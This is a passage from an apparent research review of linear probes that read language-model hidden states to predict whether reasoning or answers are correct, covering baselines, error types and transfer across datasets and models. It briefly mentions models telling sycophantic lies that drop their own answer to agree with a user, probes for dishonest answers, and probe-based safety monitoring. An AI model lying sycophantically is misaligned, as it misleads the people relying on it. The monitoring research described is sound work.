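| Text features, linear classifier | 0.755 | 0.738 |
| Confidence probe after removing five variables | 0.729 | 0.722 |

Eleven simple features thus achieve almost nine tenths of the probe's margin above chance. Before evaluating the probes, Subhnil and colleagues decided to credit a probe with using information in the hidden states only if it beat the best baseline by at least 0.05. The confidence probe fell short of that threshold, with a lead of 0.035 for the 4B model and 0.036 for the 8B model. Chance doesn't explain these leads, since the 95% intervals run from about 0.032 to 0.040.

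Adding the probe's score to the eleven text features raises their AUC by 0.037 and 0.041, to about 0.815 and 0.813, which is almost the same as the probe's AUC on its own. The probe therefore seems to capture nearly all the useful information in those features, plus a little that they lack.

The model computes its hidden states from the text, so they can't contain anything about the trace that is absent from the text, but they can make information easier to extract. A text baseline therefore measures how well its particular set of features predicts correctness, and a better text-based predictor might match or outperform the probe.

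The table's last row comes from a separate control. Subhnil and colleagues removed the linear effects of five variables from the probe's log-odds: trace length, rated difficulty, source dataset, answer length and whether the answer was a number. Almost three quarters of the margin above chance remained. But the difficulty rating comes from the dataset and may be a poor measure of how hard this model finds a problem, so some of the remaining 0.73 could still reflect difficulty. They had at least four traces per problem but did not report within-problem AUC, which would have removed this doubt.

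The probe's true lead over the text may be larger than measured because, through a technical fault, the hidden states came from up to 512 tokens earlier than intended. For about half of the traces, the hidden state recorded for the final step came from an earlier step. Subhnil and colleagues did not repeat the measurements with corrected positions.

### Which errors the probe misses

A probe that recognized hard problems should be good at flagging the ones that the model almost never solves. To check which errors the probe catches, Subhnil and colleagues cut each wrong trace at many points and had the model write a new ending 8 or 16 times from each. The share of endings that reached the right answer estimates V_t, the chance of success from step t. They then took the best chance available at that step or any later one:

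V*_t = max(V_t, V_{t+1}, ..., V_T)

This value never rises as the trace continues. They treated a trace as beyond recovery once the value was 0.1 or lower, and used this rule to define three types of failure.

- In a capability gap, the trace is beyond recovery from the start.
- A PIT is a trace that one step ruins. The value starts above 0.1 and falls to 0.1 or below partway through, for example when the model makes a sign error and builds on it.
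- In a near miss, the value stays above 0.1 throughout, so another attempt from any of the tested points could plausibly have succeeded.

The probe "misses" a wrong trace if its estimated probability of a right answer is at least 0.5 at the end.

| Type of failure | Share of wrong traces, 8B | Missed, 4B | Missed, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 53% | 72% | 80% |
| Ruined at one step | 38% | 71% | 81% |
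| Near miss | 9% | 49% | 47% |

The miss rates are high partly because of the 0.5 cutoff. When 83% of traces are right, a well-calibrated probe rarely gives a trace less than a 0.5 probability of being right. A higher cutoff would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. The differences in miss rate between rows are more informative than the miss rates themselves.

These differences don't fit a probe that tracks only difficulty. Capability gaps occur on problems that the model has little chance of solving, yet the probe misses them as often as it misses ruined traces. Among ruined traces, the 8B probe's miss rate barely changes with how close the model came to solving the problem. It misses 79% of the traces whose best chance of success was at most 25%, and 82% of those where it was above 75%.

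Wrong answer keys could create some apparent capability gaps, because a model that answers correctly would seem unable to solve the problem. After Subhnil and colleagues corrected the grading errors they had identified, the 8B miss rate for capability gaps fell only from 79.7% to 77.9%.

One plausible explanation is that the probe responds to how confident the model is in its answer. In a near miss, new endings still reach the right answer some of the time, so the model is probably not fully confident in the wrong one. After a ruined step, it may be as confident in the mistaken approach as it would be in a correct one. If so, the probe can predict correctness well on data where confident answers are usually right, but still miss most confident mistakes.

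The 8B probe's miss rate is 35 points higher for ruined traces than for near misses. This gap stayed between 34 and 39 points among traces with similar best chances of success, but fell to 12.5 points when Subhnil and colleagues also controlled for trace length, the position of the answer and rated difficulty. For the 4B model, it fell from 22 points to 3.7, below the 8-point minimum they had set in advance for a meaningful effect. Much of the pattern is therefore associated with visible features of the trace and problem, although a substantial part remains for the 8B model.

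### A second probe with the opposite order

Subhnil and colleagues trained another probe on the same hidden states, using the final label for right traces, as before, and the success rate of new endings at each point for wrong traces. The comparison uses the AUC for ruined traces against near misses, which is above 0.5 when the probe tends to score ruined traces higher.

| Probe | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
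| Trained on final labels | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Trained on success rates for wrong traces | 0.36 | 0.40 |

The first probe tends to score a ruined trace as more likely to be correct than a near miss, and the second does the reverse. Subhnil and colleagues think the new training target explains the change, because near misses by definition keep a higher success rate to the end. However, the probes also differed in how they combined steps and weighted the training data, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

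The second probe's overall AUC for correctness was only about 0.025 lower. Two probes can thus predict correctness almost equally well while differing in which kind of error they score as worse. Any claim about "the" correctness signal in a model's hidden states therefore needs to specify how the probe was trained.

The mix of errors can also affect transfer. A probe's AUC is the average of its AUCs against each type of wrong trace, weighted by how common that type is. For example, a probe with an AUC of 0.90 against near misses and 0.80 against all other failures would have an overall AUC of 0.81 if near misses made up 9% of the wrong traces, and 0.85 if they made up half. A transferred probe's AUC could therefore rise or fall by several points only because the model fails in different ways on the new dataset.

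### Finding the step that went wrong

If a probe detected errors as they occurred, it should also help find the step that ruined a trace. Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe to find that step and compared it with a rule that uses only length, always picking a step a fixed fraction of the way through the trace. The rule does fairly well because the step that ruins a trace usually comes late, at a median of 70% of the way through for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B model.

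On 2,289 ruined traces from the 4B model, the probe came within two steps of the right place 46.3% of the time, and the length rule did so 46.9% of the time. The probe did not beat the rule in any of ten training runs. Averaging five of the probes beat the rule by 2.6 points with one version of the training loss but gave no clear lead with the other. For the 8B model, the researchers tested only a different kind of probe, which scored 42.9% against 50.3% for the rule.

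This is weaker evidence against probes than it may seem. The ruined step was located using only a few new endings at each point, so even a perfect error detector might not match the labels closely. The misplaced hidden states may also have hurt these probes' performance. The comparison does show that length alone can produce a hit rate of 46%, which may seem good for long traces.

### Right and wrong answers to the same problem

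Li and Zhu's result seems to contradict the small gap between probe and text. They trained two versions of their verifier, HSRM, on Qwen3-1.7B's solutions to 500 GSM8K problems. One used the hidden states at the end of each step, and the other used the written solution. On new problems, the hidden-state version had a within-problem AUC of 0.714, while the text version had 0.519, barely better than chance.

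| | Confidence probe | HSRM |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-4B and 8B, thinking on | Qwen3-1.7B, thinking off |
| Problems | Hard mathematics | GSM8K |
| Comparison | All answers together | Answers to the same problem |
| Text baseline | Eleven chosen features | Small Transformer trained from scratch |
| AUC, hidden states | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| AUC, text | 0.78 and 0.77 | 0.52 |

Both results can hold because the text baselines are very different. HSRM's text version had to learn to read English and arithmetic from about 32,000 solutions, while the hidden states came from a model that could already do both. The researchers chose the eleven features in advance, so those features don't require any learning about language. The AUC of 0.519 therefore shows that HSRM's small text network extracted little from the text, and a better model might extract more.

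Li and Zhu's other results suggest that the text does contain useful information. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the large verifier that reads only text, was about as good as HSRM at picking one of eight GSM8K solutions. For Qwen3-4B, choosing the shortest solution was right 92.2% of the time, compared with 92.6% for HSRM. Across four datasets and four model sizes, HSRM was on average only 0.6 points more accurate than the best simple score for each setting.

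The tasks also differ. Long traces on hard problems contain many cues that a text baseline can use, because the model may backtrack, check its work or try another approach. A grade-school solution written without a reasoning trace has few of these cues.

AUC can also depend on whether it is computed over all answers or only among answers to the same problem. Frequent backtracking, for example, can indicate that a problem is hard, which helps predict correctness when all answers are compared together. It helps much less among answers to one problem, because the problem's difficulty is the same for every attempt. The eleven features could therefore have an AUC of 0.78 over all answers and a much lower one within problems. Nobody has tested this, although Subhnil and colleagues' data would allow it.

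HSRM's within-problem AUC of 0.714 is still good evidence that probes can do more than recognize difficulty, because a problem's difficulty is the same for all of its answers. It doesn't rule out that the probe is reading length, because Li and Zhu report the accuracy of choosing solutions by length but not length's within-problem AUC.

The ordinary loss that most correctness probes use rewards them for recognizing easy problems, unlike HSRM's pairwise loss. Li and Zhu also trained HSRM with an ordinary loss and measured how well this version ranked different answers to the same problem.

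| Dataset | Within-problem AUC, pairwise loss | Within-problem AUC, ordinary loss |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.718 | 0.687 |
| MATH-500 | 0.620 | 0.587 |

With the ordinary loss, HSRM keeps 86% of its margin above chance on GSM8K and about 73% on MATH-500. Evidently, a probe can learn to compare answers to the same problem even when it could also learn difficulty. This makes it more likely that the probes in the transfer studies do so too, although they are mostly simpler and often judge intermediate answers. The signal can be modest, however. On MATH-500, HSRM scores a right answer above a wrong answer to the same problem about 59% of the time.

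### When the dataset gives away the label

Probes can also pick up differences between datasets that have nothing to do with reasoning. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to tell which of three kinds of reasoning a question called for. They drew the 250 questions of each kind from a different dataset: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction, and αNLI, which asks for the best explanation of two observations, for abduction. The probes read the hidden state of Qwen3-14B at the last token of the prompt, before the model began to answer. The probe at layer 32 of 40 was 100% accurate.

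Since each kind of reasoning came from one dataset, the probe might only have recognized the dataset. Sahoo and colleagues applied several controls.

- A probe trained to name the dataset was also 100% accurate. This was bound to happen, because the two sets of labels were identical except for their names.
- A classifier given only the number of answer options was 33.3% accurate, which is chance. This figure is puzzling. Only αNLI has two options, so a classifier could identify all of its questions and guess between the other two datasets, for an accuracy of about 67%.
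- On the two datasets with four options, the original probe was still almost perfect, so the number of options doesn't explain its success.
- After the researchers removed the linear effects of dataset, option count and response length from the hidden states, accuracy fell from 100% to about 33.5%.

Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the separation is entirely due to format. The last control can't establish this, because the dataset and the kind of reasoning coincide exactly. Removing the effect of one also removes the effect of the other, so accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model did represent kinds of reasoning. They acknowledge that the procedure may remove genuine signal, and they leave a version that removes only the effects of option count and length to future work.

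They also tried to change the model's reasoning while it answered by adding the difference between two groups' average hidden states. This corrected 40.0% of previously wrong answers, compared with an average of 31.7% for random directions of the same size. Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well, and the test used at most 15 questions, too few to detect a moderate effect. When they compared the written reasoning with descriptions of the three kinds, it matched the intended kind 42.5% of the time, against 33.3% by chance.

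The experiment did not involve correctness, but the same problem arises when researchers train a correctness probe on a mixture of datasets. Qwen3-14B answered 73.2% of the LogiQA questions correctly, 91.2% of the αNLI questions and 93.6% of the ARC questions. A score based only on which dataset a question came from would have an AUC of 0.69 across all 750 answers. The 100% accuracy shows that this information is very easy to obtain from hidden states.

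A probe trained on a single dataset can't use this shortcut, so the shortcut doesn't explain why Zhang and colleagues' probes transfer from GSM8K to MATH. But a single dataset can also contain groups, such as the subjects and difficulty levels in MATH, and the model may do better on some than on others.

### Controls for a transfer claim

A transfer study can rule out most of these alternatives with a few additions.

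1. Train a probe on the target with the same model.
2. Compare answers to the same problem, through within-problem AUC or by choosing one of several answers. This removes difficulty and dataset identity as explanations.
3. Train a text or length baseline on the source and move it to the target unchanged. If it transfers as well as the probe does, successful transfer is not evidence of anything special about hidden states.
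4. When the source mixes several datasets, use equal numbers of right and wrong answers from each one. Doing this for every problem is better still, since difficulty then can't predict the label during training.

The table shows how the main transfer tests compare on the first three.

| Transfer test | Target-trained probe | Comparison within a problem | Text or length baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
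| Probes between GSM8K, MATH, AIME and KnowLogic | Yes, with reliable AUCs for one model | No | No |
| Bare sums to word problems | Yes | No | Fixed equation format limits both cues |
| HSRM to OlympiadBench | No | Choosing one of eight | Yes, EORM trained on the same source |
| ReProbe to planning and science | No | Choosing one of ten, for science and general questions | Existing text verifiers, not trained on the same source |
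| CLUE to GPQA | No | Ranking 64 answers | No, only voting and model confidence |

None of these tests has all three controls. HSRM's test comes closest, although its text baseline, EORM, may be weak. The fourth control matters most for CLUE, which draws equal numbers of right and wrong traces from AIME and MATH combined. The wrong traces probably come disproportionately from AIME, so CLUE's averages for right and wrong traces may differ partly because AIME problems are harder.

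Zhang and colleagues could add the second control without rerunning any model. The 8B Llama's MATH test set has 491 problems with about seven intermediate answers each, and many of these problems probably have both right and wrong answers. But each problem's answers come in order from a single trace. If the model tends to correct its early mistakes, later answers will be right more often, and a score that only counted the answers so far would have a within-problem AUC above 0.5, so the probe would have to beat that score as well.

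## Do different datasets share one internal signal of correctness?

Different datasets probably share part of an internal signal of correctness, at least in instruction-tuned models, but a probe trained on a single dataset often misses that part. Training on several datasets at once seems to recover more of it. Almost all of the evidence comes from short answers and single statements, so it is only indirect evidence about long reasoning traces.

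### Probes as directions

A linear probe's weights form a vector w in the same space as the hidden states, and its score for a hidden state measures how far that state lies along the direction of w. If correctness had the same direction everywhere, probes trained on different datasets should point roughly the same way. The usual measure of this is cosine similarity:

cos(w_A, w_B) = (w_A · w_B) / (‖w_A‖ ‖w_B‖)

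The cosine is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular. A hidden state in the 7B version of Qwen2 has 3,584 entries, so two random directions typically have a cosine within about 1/√3584, or 0.017, of zero. A cosine of 0.1 is therefore small, but larger than chance would usually give.

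A probe with an AUC below 0.5 tends to score wrong answers above right ones. Reversing the sign of every weight would turn an AUC of 0.18 into 0.82, so the scores of a probe at 0.18 are related to the labels, but in the wrong direction. An AUC of 0.5 would stay at 0.5. A developer needs some labeled target answers to use a reversed probe, because the scores alone don't show that they are reversed.

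Perpendicular probes often have AUCs above or below 0.5 on each other's datasets. Suppose probe A uses only the first entry of the hidden state and probe B only the second, so their cosine is 0. If hidden states in B's dataset that are high in the first entry tend to be low in the second, A will tend to give low scores to the answers that B scores highly. When B ranks those answers well, A's AUC falls below 0.5.

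Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, used a version of the cosine that accounts for such correlations:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / √((w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) · (w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the target's hidden states, which records how their entries vary together. This weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores (before the sigmoid) on the target. Ying and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to detect false statements and dishonest answers, then tested each probe on the other datasets. The weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in AUC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

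The 98% is less surprising given that the target-trained probes had AUCs above 0.95. Their scores nearly reproduced the labels, so any probe whose scores correlate with theirs has to rank the answers well. The comparison still shows that a low ordinary cosine is poor evidence of separate signals.

### Training on one dataset or several

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They gave each model a question with a prewritten right or wrong answer, rather than having it write its own, and recorded the hidden state at the last token.

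They reduced each hidden state to five numbers with partial least squares, a method that finds the directions along which hidden states vary most closely with the labels. They then tested the probes on SciQ (science questions), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and FEVER (factual claims to verify). For comparison, they trained each joint probe on three datasets, excluding the one it was tested on.

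The table gives the average AUC over the three targets. The last column averages separate results for probes trained on each target. Those probes used eight numbers per hidden state rather than five, so the comparison is approximate.

| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA only | Trained jointly, without the target | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| GPT-2, 355M | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
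| GPT-2, 774M | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

The probes trained only on TruthfulQA transfer badly, and several do no better than guessing. Joint training helps for all five larger models, where the joint probes keep 62% to 93% of the margin above chance achieved by probes trained on the target dataset. For the GPT-2 models, the joint probes keep at most 27%.

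The gains from joint training may be smaller than the table suggests, because Cho and colleagues' appendix gives higher scores for some of the single-source probes. For Qwen2-1.5B, these probes average 0.65 in the appendix rather than 0.53, which reduces the gain from 0.32 to 0.20. For the largest GPT-2 model, they average 0.56, so joint training adds nothing.

The three GPT-2 models are also the only ones in the table with fewer than 1 billion parameters and the only ones without instruction tuning, so either difference could explain their results. Ying and colleagues' results suggest that instruction tuning doesn't always make signals more alike. They trained probes on true and false statements, then tested them on sycophantic lies, where the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. The probes reached an AUC of 0.74 in the base version of Llama-70B but only 0.62 in the tuned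 version.

Cho and colleagues think that joint training works because a probe trained on several datasets has to use a direction that fits them all. A simpler explanation is that the added datasets resemble the target. When the target is SciQ, for example, the joint training data includes CommonsenseQA and FEVER, which may be closer to SciQ than TruthfulQA is.

As a baseline, Cho and colleagues asked Qwen2-7B whether each answer was true. The probability it gave to "yes" predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.93 to 0.95 on the three target datasets, SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER, but only 0.48, about chance, on the source dataset, TruthfulQA. A probe trained on CommonsenseQA alone might therefore do as well on SciQ as the joint probe does. Results from probes trained on a single dataset other than TruthfulQA would settle this, but Cho and colleagues report none.

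The single-source probes did provide evidence of a shared signal. With Qwen2-7B, a TruthfulQA probe that used all 3,584 entries scored 0.50 on SciQ, 0.47 on CommonsenseQA and 0.69 on FEVER. After the reduction to five numbers, the scores rose to 0.64, 0.61 and 0.79. The reduction used only TruthfulQA labels, so it can't have adapted the probe to the other datasets. It probably removed features that helped on TruthfulQA but lowered the probe's scores elsewhere.

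### The reversal on HaluEval

On a fifth dataset, HaluEval, the TruthfulQA probes scored between 0.18 and 0.47. Probes trained on HaluEval reached 0.98 to 0.99, and the absolute cosine between the TruthfulQA and HaluEval directions was only 0.08. Cho and colleagues conclude that HaluEval contains a signal of correctness, but in a different direction from TruthfulQA's. They left HaluEval out of the averages above because its format, which combines a passage, a question and an answer, differs so much from TruthfulQA's.

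The HaluEval probes probably don't detect correctness at all. A target-trained probe on the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million parameters and dates from 2019, reaches an AUC of 0.98 on HaluEval. Probes on the same model reach only 0.58 on SciQ and 0.55 on CommonsenseQA. A model that weak is unlikely to encode which HaluEval answers are right. The probe more likely detects a difference in style or length between the right and wrong answers.

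Cho and colleagues checked for such shortcuts. Length alone gave an AUC of 0.54, and a probe still scored 0.93 on paraphrases it had not seen. But they seem to have run these checks on TruthfulQA, where each question comes with both right and wrong answers. One of the two nearly perpendicular directions may therefore represent correctness and the other writing style. If so, the pair is weak evidence about whether correctness has one direction or two.

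### Transfer that works one way

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, on answers it wrote itself. The model first answered each question briefly and without reasoning. The researchers then showed it its answer, asked whether that answer was correct, and asked for a second one. They recorded the hidden state at the line break after the first answer, before the model had read the request to check it.

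They did this for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and for MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For MNLI they kept only the "neither" cases, because Gemma rarely revised its answer on the rest. The table gives the AUCs and the cosine between the two probes.

| What the probe predicts | Within TriviaQA | Within MNLI | TriviaQA to MNLI | MNLI to TriviaQA | Cosine |
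|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's verdict on its first answer | 0.986 | 0.868 | 0.587 | 0.934 | 0.13 |
| Whether the second answer is right | 0.891 | 0.697 | 0.560 | 0.549 | 0.05 |
| The same, after the model changed a wrong answer | 0.621 | 0.862 | 0.547 | 0.477 | 0.03 |

For the model's verdict, the MNLI probe keeps 89% of the margin that a probe trained on TriviaQA achieves there, while the TriviaQA probe keeps only 24% of the corresponding margin on MNLI. The angle between the probes can't explain this difference because it is the same for both directions of transfer. The weighted cosine can differ by direction because it uses the target dataset's covariance, which may be quite different for the two datasets.

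Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the MNLI probe relied on a general feature that also exists in TriviaQA, while the TriviaQA probe relied on features specific to trivia. A similar difference could explain the uneven transfer between GSM8K and KnowLogic.

The label behind the 0.934 is the model's verdict on its own answer, though, so the result is not evidence of a shared correctness signal. Gemma endorsed 68% of its wrong TriviaQA answers. Across all TriviaQA answers, the probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the verdict but only 0.46 with correctness. The signal that transfers predicts whether the model will approve of its answer.

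The probes in the other two rows do use correctness as the label, and they barely transfer. They predict whether the model's answer will be right before the model writes it. As Kumaran and colleagues suggest, that may depend on the model's knowledge about the particular question, and there is little reason to expect such knowledge to take the same form in trivia and in sentence comparison.

### Transfer among three sets of factual questions

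*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) tested all six transfers among three datasets: PopQA, TriviaQA and the new ConfabQA, which has 784 questions on science, history, culture and cinema. The probes used the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything, to predict whether its answer would be correct. Refusals counted as incorrect.

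Kazei measured each probe's margin, which is its accuracy minus the accuracy of always predicting the more common label.

| Model | Average margin within a dataset | Average margin after transfer | Share kept | Transfers with a positive margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.9 points | 15.2 points | 81% | 5 of 6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 13.1 points | −7.0 points | −54% | 4 of 6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.7 points | −1.2 points | −14% | 3 of 6 |

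Gemma's average is negative because of two transfers to PopQA. Always predicting the more common label there is right 80.2% of the time, while the ConfabQA probe is right 38.3% of the time and the TriviaQA probe 46.8%. Gemma's other four transfers beat the common-label baseline by 8.3 points on average.

The two failures may come from a misplaced threshold rather than a different direction. Most answers on PopQA are presumably incorrect, so a probe that ranked Gemma's answers perfectly but scored all of them above its threshold for "correct" would be right only 19.8% of the time. AUC would distinguish the two explanations, but Kazei reports accuracy for this test.

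Llama's refusals make its result harder to interpret. It refused 475 of the 487 ConfabQA questions about recent events that it failed to answer correctly. It got one recent question right, compared with about 81% of the older ones. A rule that labeled every older question correct and every recent one incorrect would be 92.6% accurate on ConfabQA. The probes transferred from PopQA and TriviaQA were 94.0% and 93.8% accurate, so they may do little more than recognize questions that Llama is about to refuse. Kazei's figures imply that Llama keeps about 65% of its margin without these two transfers, instead of 81%.

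Llama's signal probably reflects more than refusals. When Kazei removed refusals from PopQA and TriviaQA and trained new probes within each dataset, about 83% of the probes' lead over question-only classifiers remained. The transfer test, however, still included refusals. Kazei suspects that Llama's training explains its advantage, since Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse questions that it tended to answer confidently and wrongly. Nobody has tested this by changing the training within one model family.

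A hidden state from before the answer can reflect whether the model knows the topic or how hard the question is, but it can't contain errors in the answer. Kazei's test is therefore closer to predicting whether an answer will be correct than to checking it, and a correctness probe on a reasoning trace could detect errors that such a prediction would miss.

### Errors in reasoning steps

Reasoning steps can go wrong in more ways than short factual answers. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes a classifier trained to detect wrong steps from the structure of attribution graphs, which map how a model's internal features influenced one another while it produced a step. The researchers found that the classifier predicted errors well.

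The patterns that marked an error were "highly domain-specific", meaning that failures in different reasoning tasks produced different structures. The researchers sometimes corrected the model's reasoning by changing individual features that their analysis had picked out, so the patterns seem to involve part of what causes the errors.

This is evidence that errors do not all arise in the same way, and it fits the guess that a probe trained on grade-school calculation errors would miss mistaken approaches to harder problems. It is weaker evidence against a shared direction in the hidden states. Two computations can fail in different ways and still leave the model in a similar state, for example one in which several results are still possible. A probe applied at the end of a step could detect that state in both tasks, even if the graphs had little in common.

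### Three hypotheses

The results so far suggest three ways in which correctness could appear in hidden states.

The first possibility is that the datasets share one correctness direction. Probes trained on different datasets would then differ mainly because of noise. For any two datasets, a probe trained on either one would score close to a probe trained on the other when both are tested on that other dataset. Joint training would help only by supplying more examples.

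Another possibility is that many datasets share a subspace, a small set of directions that each dataset combines in different proportions. Suppose there are two such directions, and correct answers lie towards (1, 1) in dataset A and towards (1, −1) in dataset B. These are perpendicular, so a probe trained on A could fail on B. Training on both cancels the second coordinate and leaves (1, 0), which works at least partly on any dataset where the first coordinate is positive. This hypothesis predicts that probes trained on a single dataset transfer unevenly, and that joint training improves transfer to new datasets.

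The third hypothesis is that probes learn different, unrelated features on each dataset. Transfer would then be near or below chance, unless two datasets happened to share a shortcut such as difficulty. Training on several datasets together would not help on a dataset that was left out.

| Hypothesis | Results that fit | Results that don't |
|---|---|---|
| One shared direction | GSM8K and MATH, in both directions | TriviaQA to MNLI; TruthfulQA to ordinary questions |
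| Several directions in a shared subspace | Gains from joint training in larger models; gains from reducing TruthfulQA hidden states to five numbers | No clear gains in the GPT-2 models |
| Unrelated features | HaluEval; error patterns in attribution graphs; correctness of second answers | Gains from joint training, if similar datasets don't explain them |

The second hypothesis fits the short-answer results best, but it is also the most flexible, because some mixture of directions could explain almost any pattern of partial transfer. Its strongest support comes from joint training, but that support would be weaker if the added datasets simply resembled the targets.

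The hypotheses can also be true together. Ying and colleagues looked for general and specific signals in the same model, using five kinds of true and false statements (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) and several kinds of dishonest answers.

1. They trained a probe on all the domains at once and noted its direction.
2. They removed that direction from every hidden state, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this. Each round gave a direction perpendicular to the earlier ones that still worked in every domain.
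3. After removing four of these general directions, they trained probes on one domain at a time.

The probes from the last step were still accurate in their own domains but fell towards chance in the others, so Llama-3.3-70B's hidden states contain domain-specific information about truth as well as any general information. When the researchers added the domain-specific directions to the hidden states, the model's confidence in right answers rose relative to wrong ones. Adding the general direction made the model perform slightly worse. A direction that works for probing across domains may therefore play no part in how the model produces correct answers.

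The evidence for the general directions is less clear, because their training data included every domain on which Ying and colleagues tested them. Suppose correctness appears only in the first entry of the hidden state in dataset A and only in the second in dataset B, and the other entry barely varies in each dataset. The sum of the two entries then ranks answers well in both datasets, even though they share no signal of correctness. A probe trained on several datasets is therefore convincing evidence of a shared signal only if it also works on a dataset left out of its training. The transfer among the five kinds of statement meets this condition, because each probe was trained on only one kind.

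### What a failed transfer shows

When a probe fails to transfer, the model often still has a signal of correctness on the target dataset, which a probe trained on that dataset can detect. With Mistral-7B, the probe trained on TruthfulQA averages 0.39 on three other datasets, but probes trained on those datasets average 0.91. The hidden states contained information about the labels, but the transferred probe used the wrong direction.

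However, a probe trained on the target dataset could score well whether the two datasets share a signal or have separate ones. The probe may also be detecting something other than correctness, as GPT-2's near-perfect score on HaluEval illustrates.

Ying and colleagues similarly argue that a probe trained on one domain may learn a mixture of general and domain-specific directions, and that the specific ones can make it rank examples poorly in other domains. The probes they discuss were trained on statements and scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. On this account, the low scores reflect what the probes could learn from their training data. Good transfer between two datasets also does not rule out signals specific to each.

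### From short answers to long traces

The lessons about angles, reversals and target-trained probes apply to any linear probe, but the effects may differ in size for reasoning traces, for at least two reasons. Hidden states from these traces come after reasoning that the model wrote itself, so they can reflect whether that reasoning was coherent. They can also reflect length and backtracking, which could help a probe transfer even if the datasets share no direction for correctness.

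Probes trained on reasoning traces seem to transfer better than probes trained on short answers. The transferred AUCs reported above for Zhang and colleagues' probes are all at least 0.55, even between mathematics and logic, and many are above 0.80. The closest result to HaluEval's reversal is the below-chance score of Ni and colleagues' linear probe on calendar planning.

Joint training with the target dataset left out would best distinguish between the hypotheses for reasoning traces. One could train a probe on GSM8K and KnowLogic traces together, test it on MATH, and compare it with probes trained on the same total number of examples from each source alone. If the joint probe beat both, the sources would probably share a signal that training on either one alone does not isolate. If it only matched the GSM8K probe, the similarity between GSM8K and MATH, both mathematics datasets, would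 be enough to explain the transfer.

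## Does a probe trained on one model work on another?

A probe trained on one model can work on another if researchers first convert both models' hidden states into shared coordinates. Copying the probe's weights directly gives results no better than chance, even between models of the same size. With shared coordinates, probes that predict success on MATH problems transferred between four models with a modest loss in performance, but failed on a fifth. The successful transfers may reflect problem difficulty, which is probably similar for different models, more than a shared signal of correctness.

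### Why a probe can't simply be copied

A linear probe often can't be copied between models of different sizes because their hidden states differ in length. Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states have 4,096 entries, for example, and Qwen2.5-3B's have 2,048. Models also differ in their number of layers, so layer 25 of one model may have no obvious counterpart in another.

A probe trained on one model can fail on another even if their hidden states are the same size. Suppose two models contain exactly the same information, but the second model's hidden states are rotated, so that h′ = Qh for some rotation matrix Q. A probe with weights w computes w·h on the first model and w·Qh on the second, which is generally a different number. The right weights for the second model would be Qw, but finding Q requires data from both models.

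In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) copied probes directly between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers and 4,096 entries per hidden state. The probes predicted either which option a model would choose on a multiple-choice question or which option was correct. After copying, their AUCs averaged 0.48 and ranged from 0.20 to 0.70, as one would expect from directions with no systematic relation to the labels. Copied probes for detecting unsafe responses averaged 0.50. The researchers did not try direct copying on mathematics, but there is little reason to expect a better result there.

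Copying a probe to another model works better when one model is a modified version of the other. Bakker and Louizos trained probes to recognize unsafe prompts in two Qwen2.5 models, then fine-tuned the models on 256 or 512 examples to refuse harmful requests. The original probes still mostly worked on the fine-tuned models, though their AUC fell by between 0.05 and 0.10.

### Three experiments that look alike

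Researchers report "cross-model" results from three different kinds of experiment, and only one of them moves a probe.

In a full transfer test, researchers train the probe on model A's hidden states and apply it to model B's hidden states as B writes its own answers. If the probe works, the two models represent something relevant to the label in a similar way. Some methods first train a translation between the models. ACT-ViT, an earlier system that Bakker and Louizos discuss, trains a separate linear adapter for each language model, so it does not fully test transfer.

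A probe can also score another model's traces without being applied to that model's hidden states. Researchers feed the text of model B's trace into model A, and a probe trained on A scores A's hidden states. The probe gets information about B's computation only through the text. Zhou and colleagues used this arrangement for their stopping rules, with a Qwen model processing DeepSeek-R1's traces. It is useful when a developer can't access the hidden states of the model that generated the trace, but running every trace through a second model adds computation.

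A third kind of experiment repeats the whole training procedure on a new model. Li and Zhu present one under the heading "Cross-Family Generalization". They had three Llama models write solutions to GSM8K and MATH-500 problems, then trained a new HSRM and a new EORM, the text-only verifier, on each model's solutions. HSRM chose a correct solution more often than EORM in all six comparisons, by 3.1 to 8.1 percentage points on GSM8K and 3.6 to 4.5 points on MATH-500. The training procedure therefore isn't limited to the Qwen3 models on which Li and Zhu developed it. But they didn't use a verifier trained on Qwen3's hidden states to score Llama solutions, so the experiment doesn't test whether a probe trained on one model works on another.

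### Describing an answer by its angles to other examples

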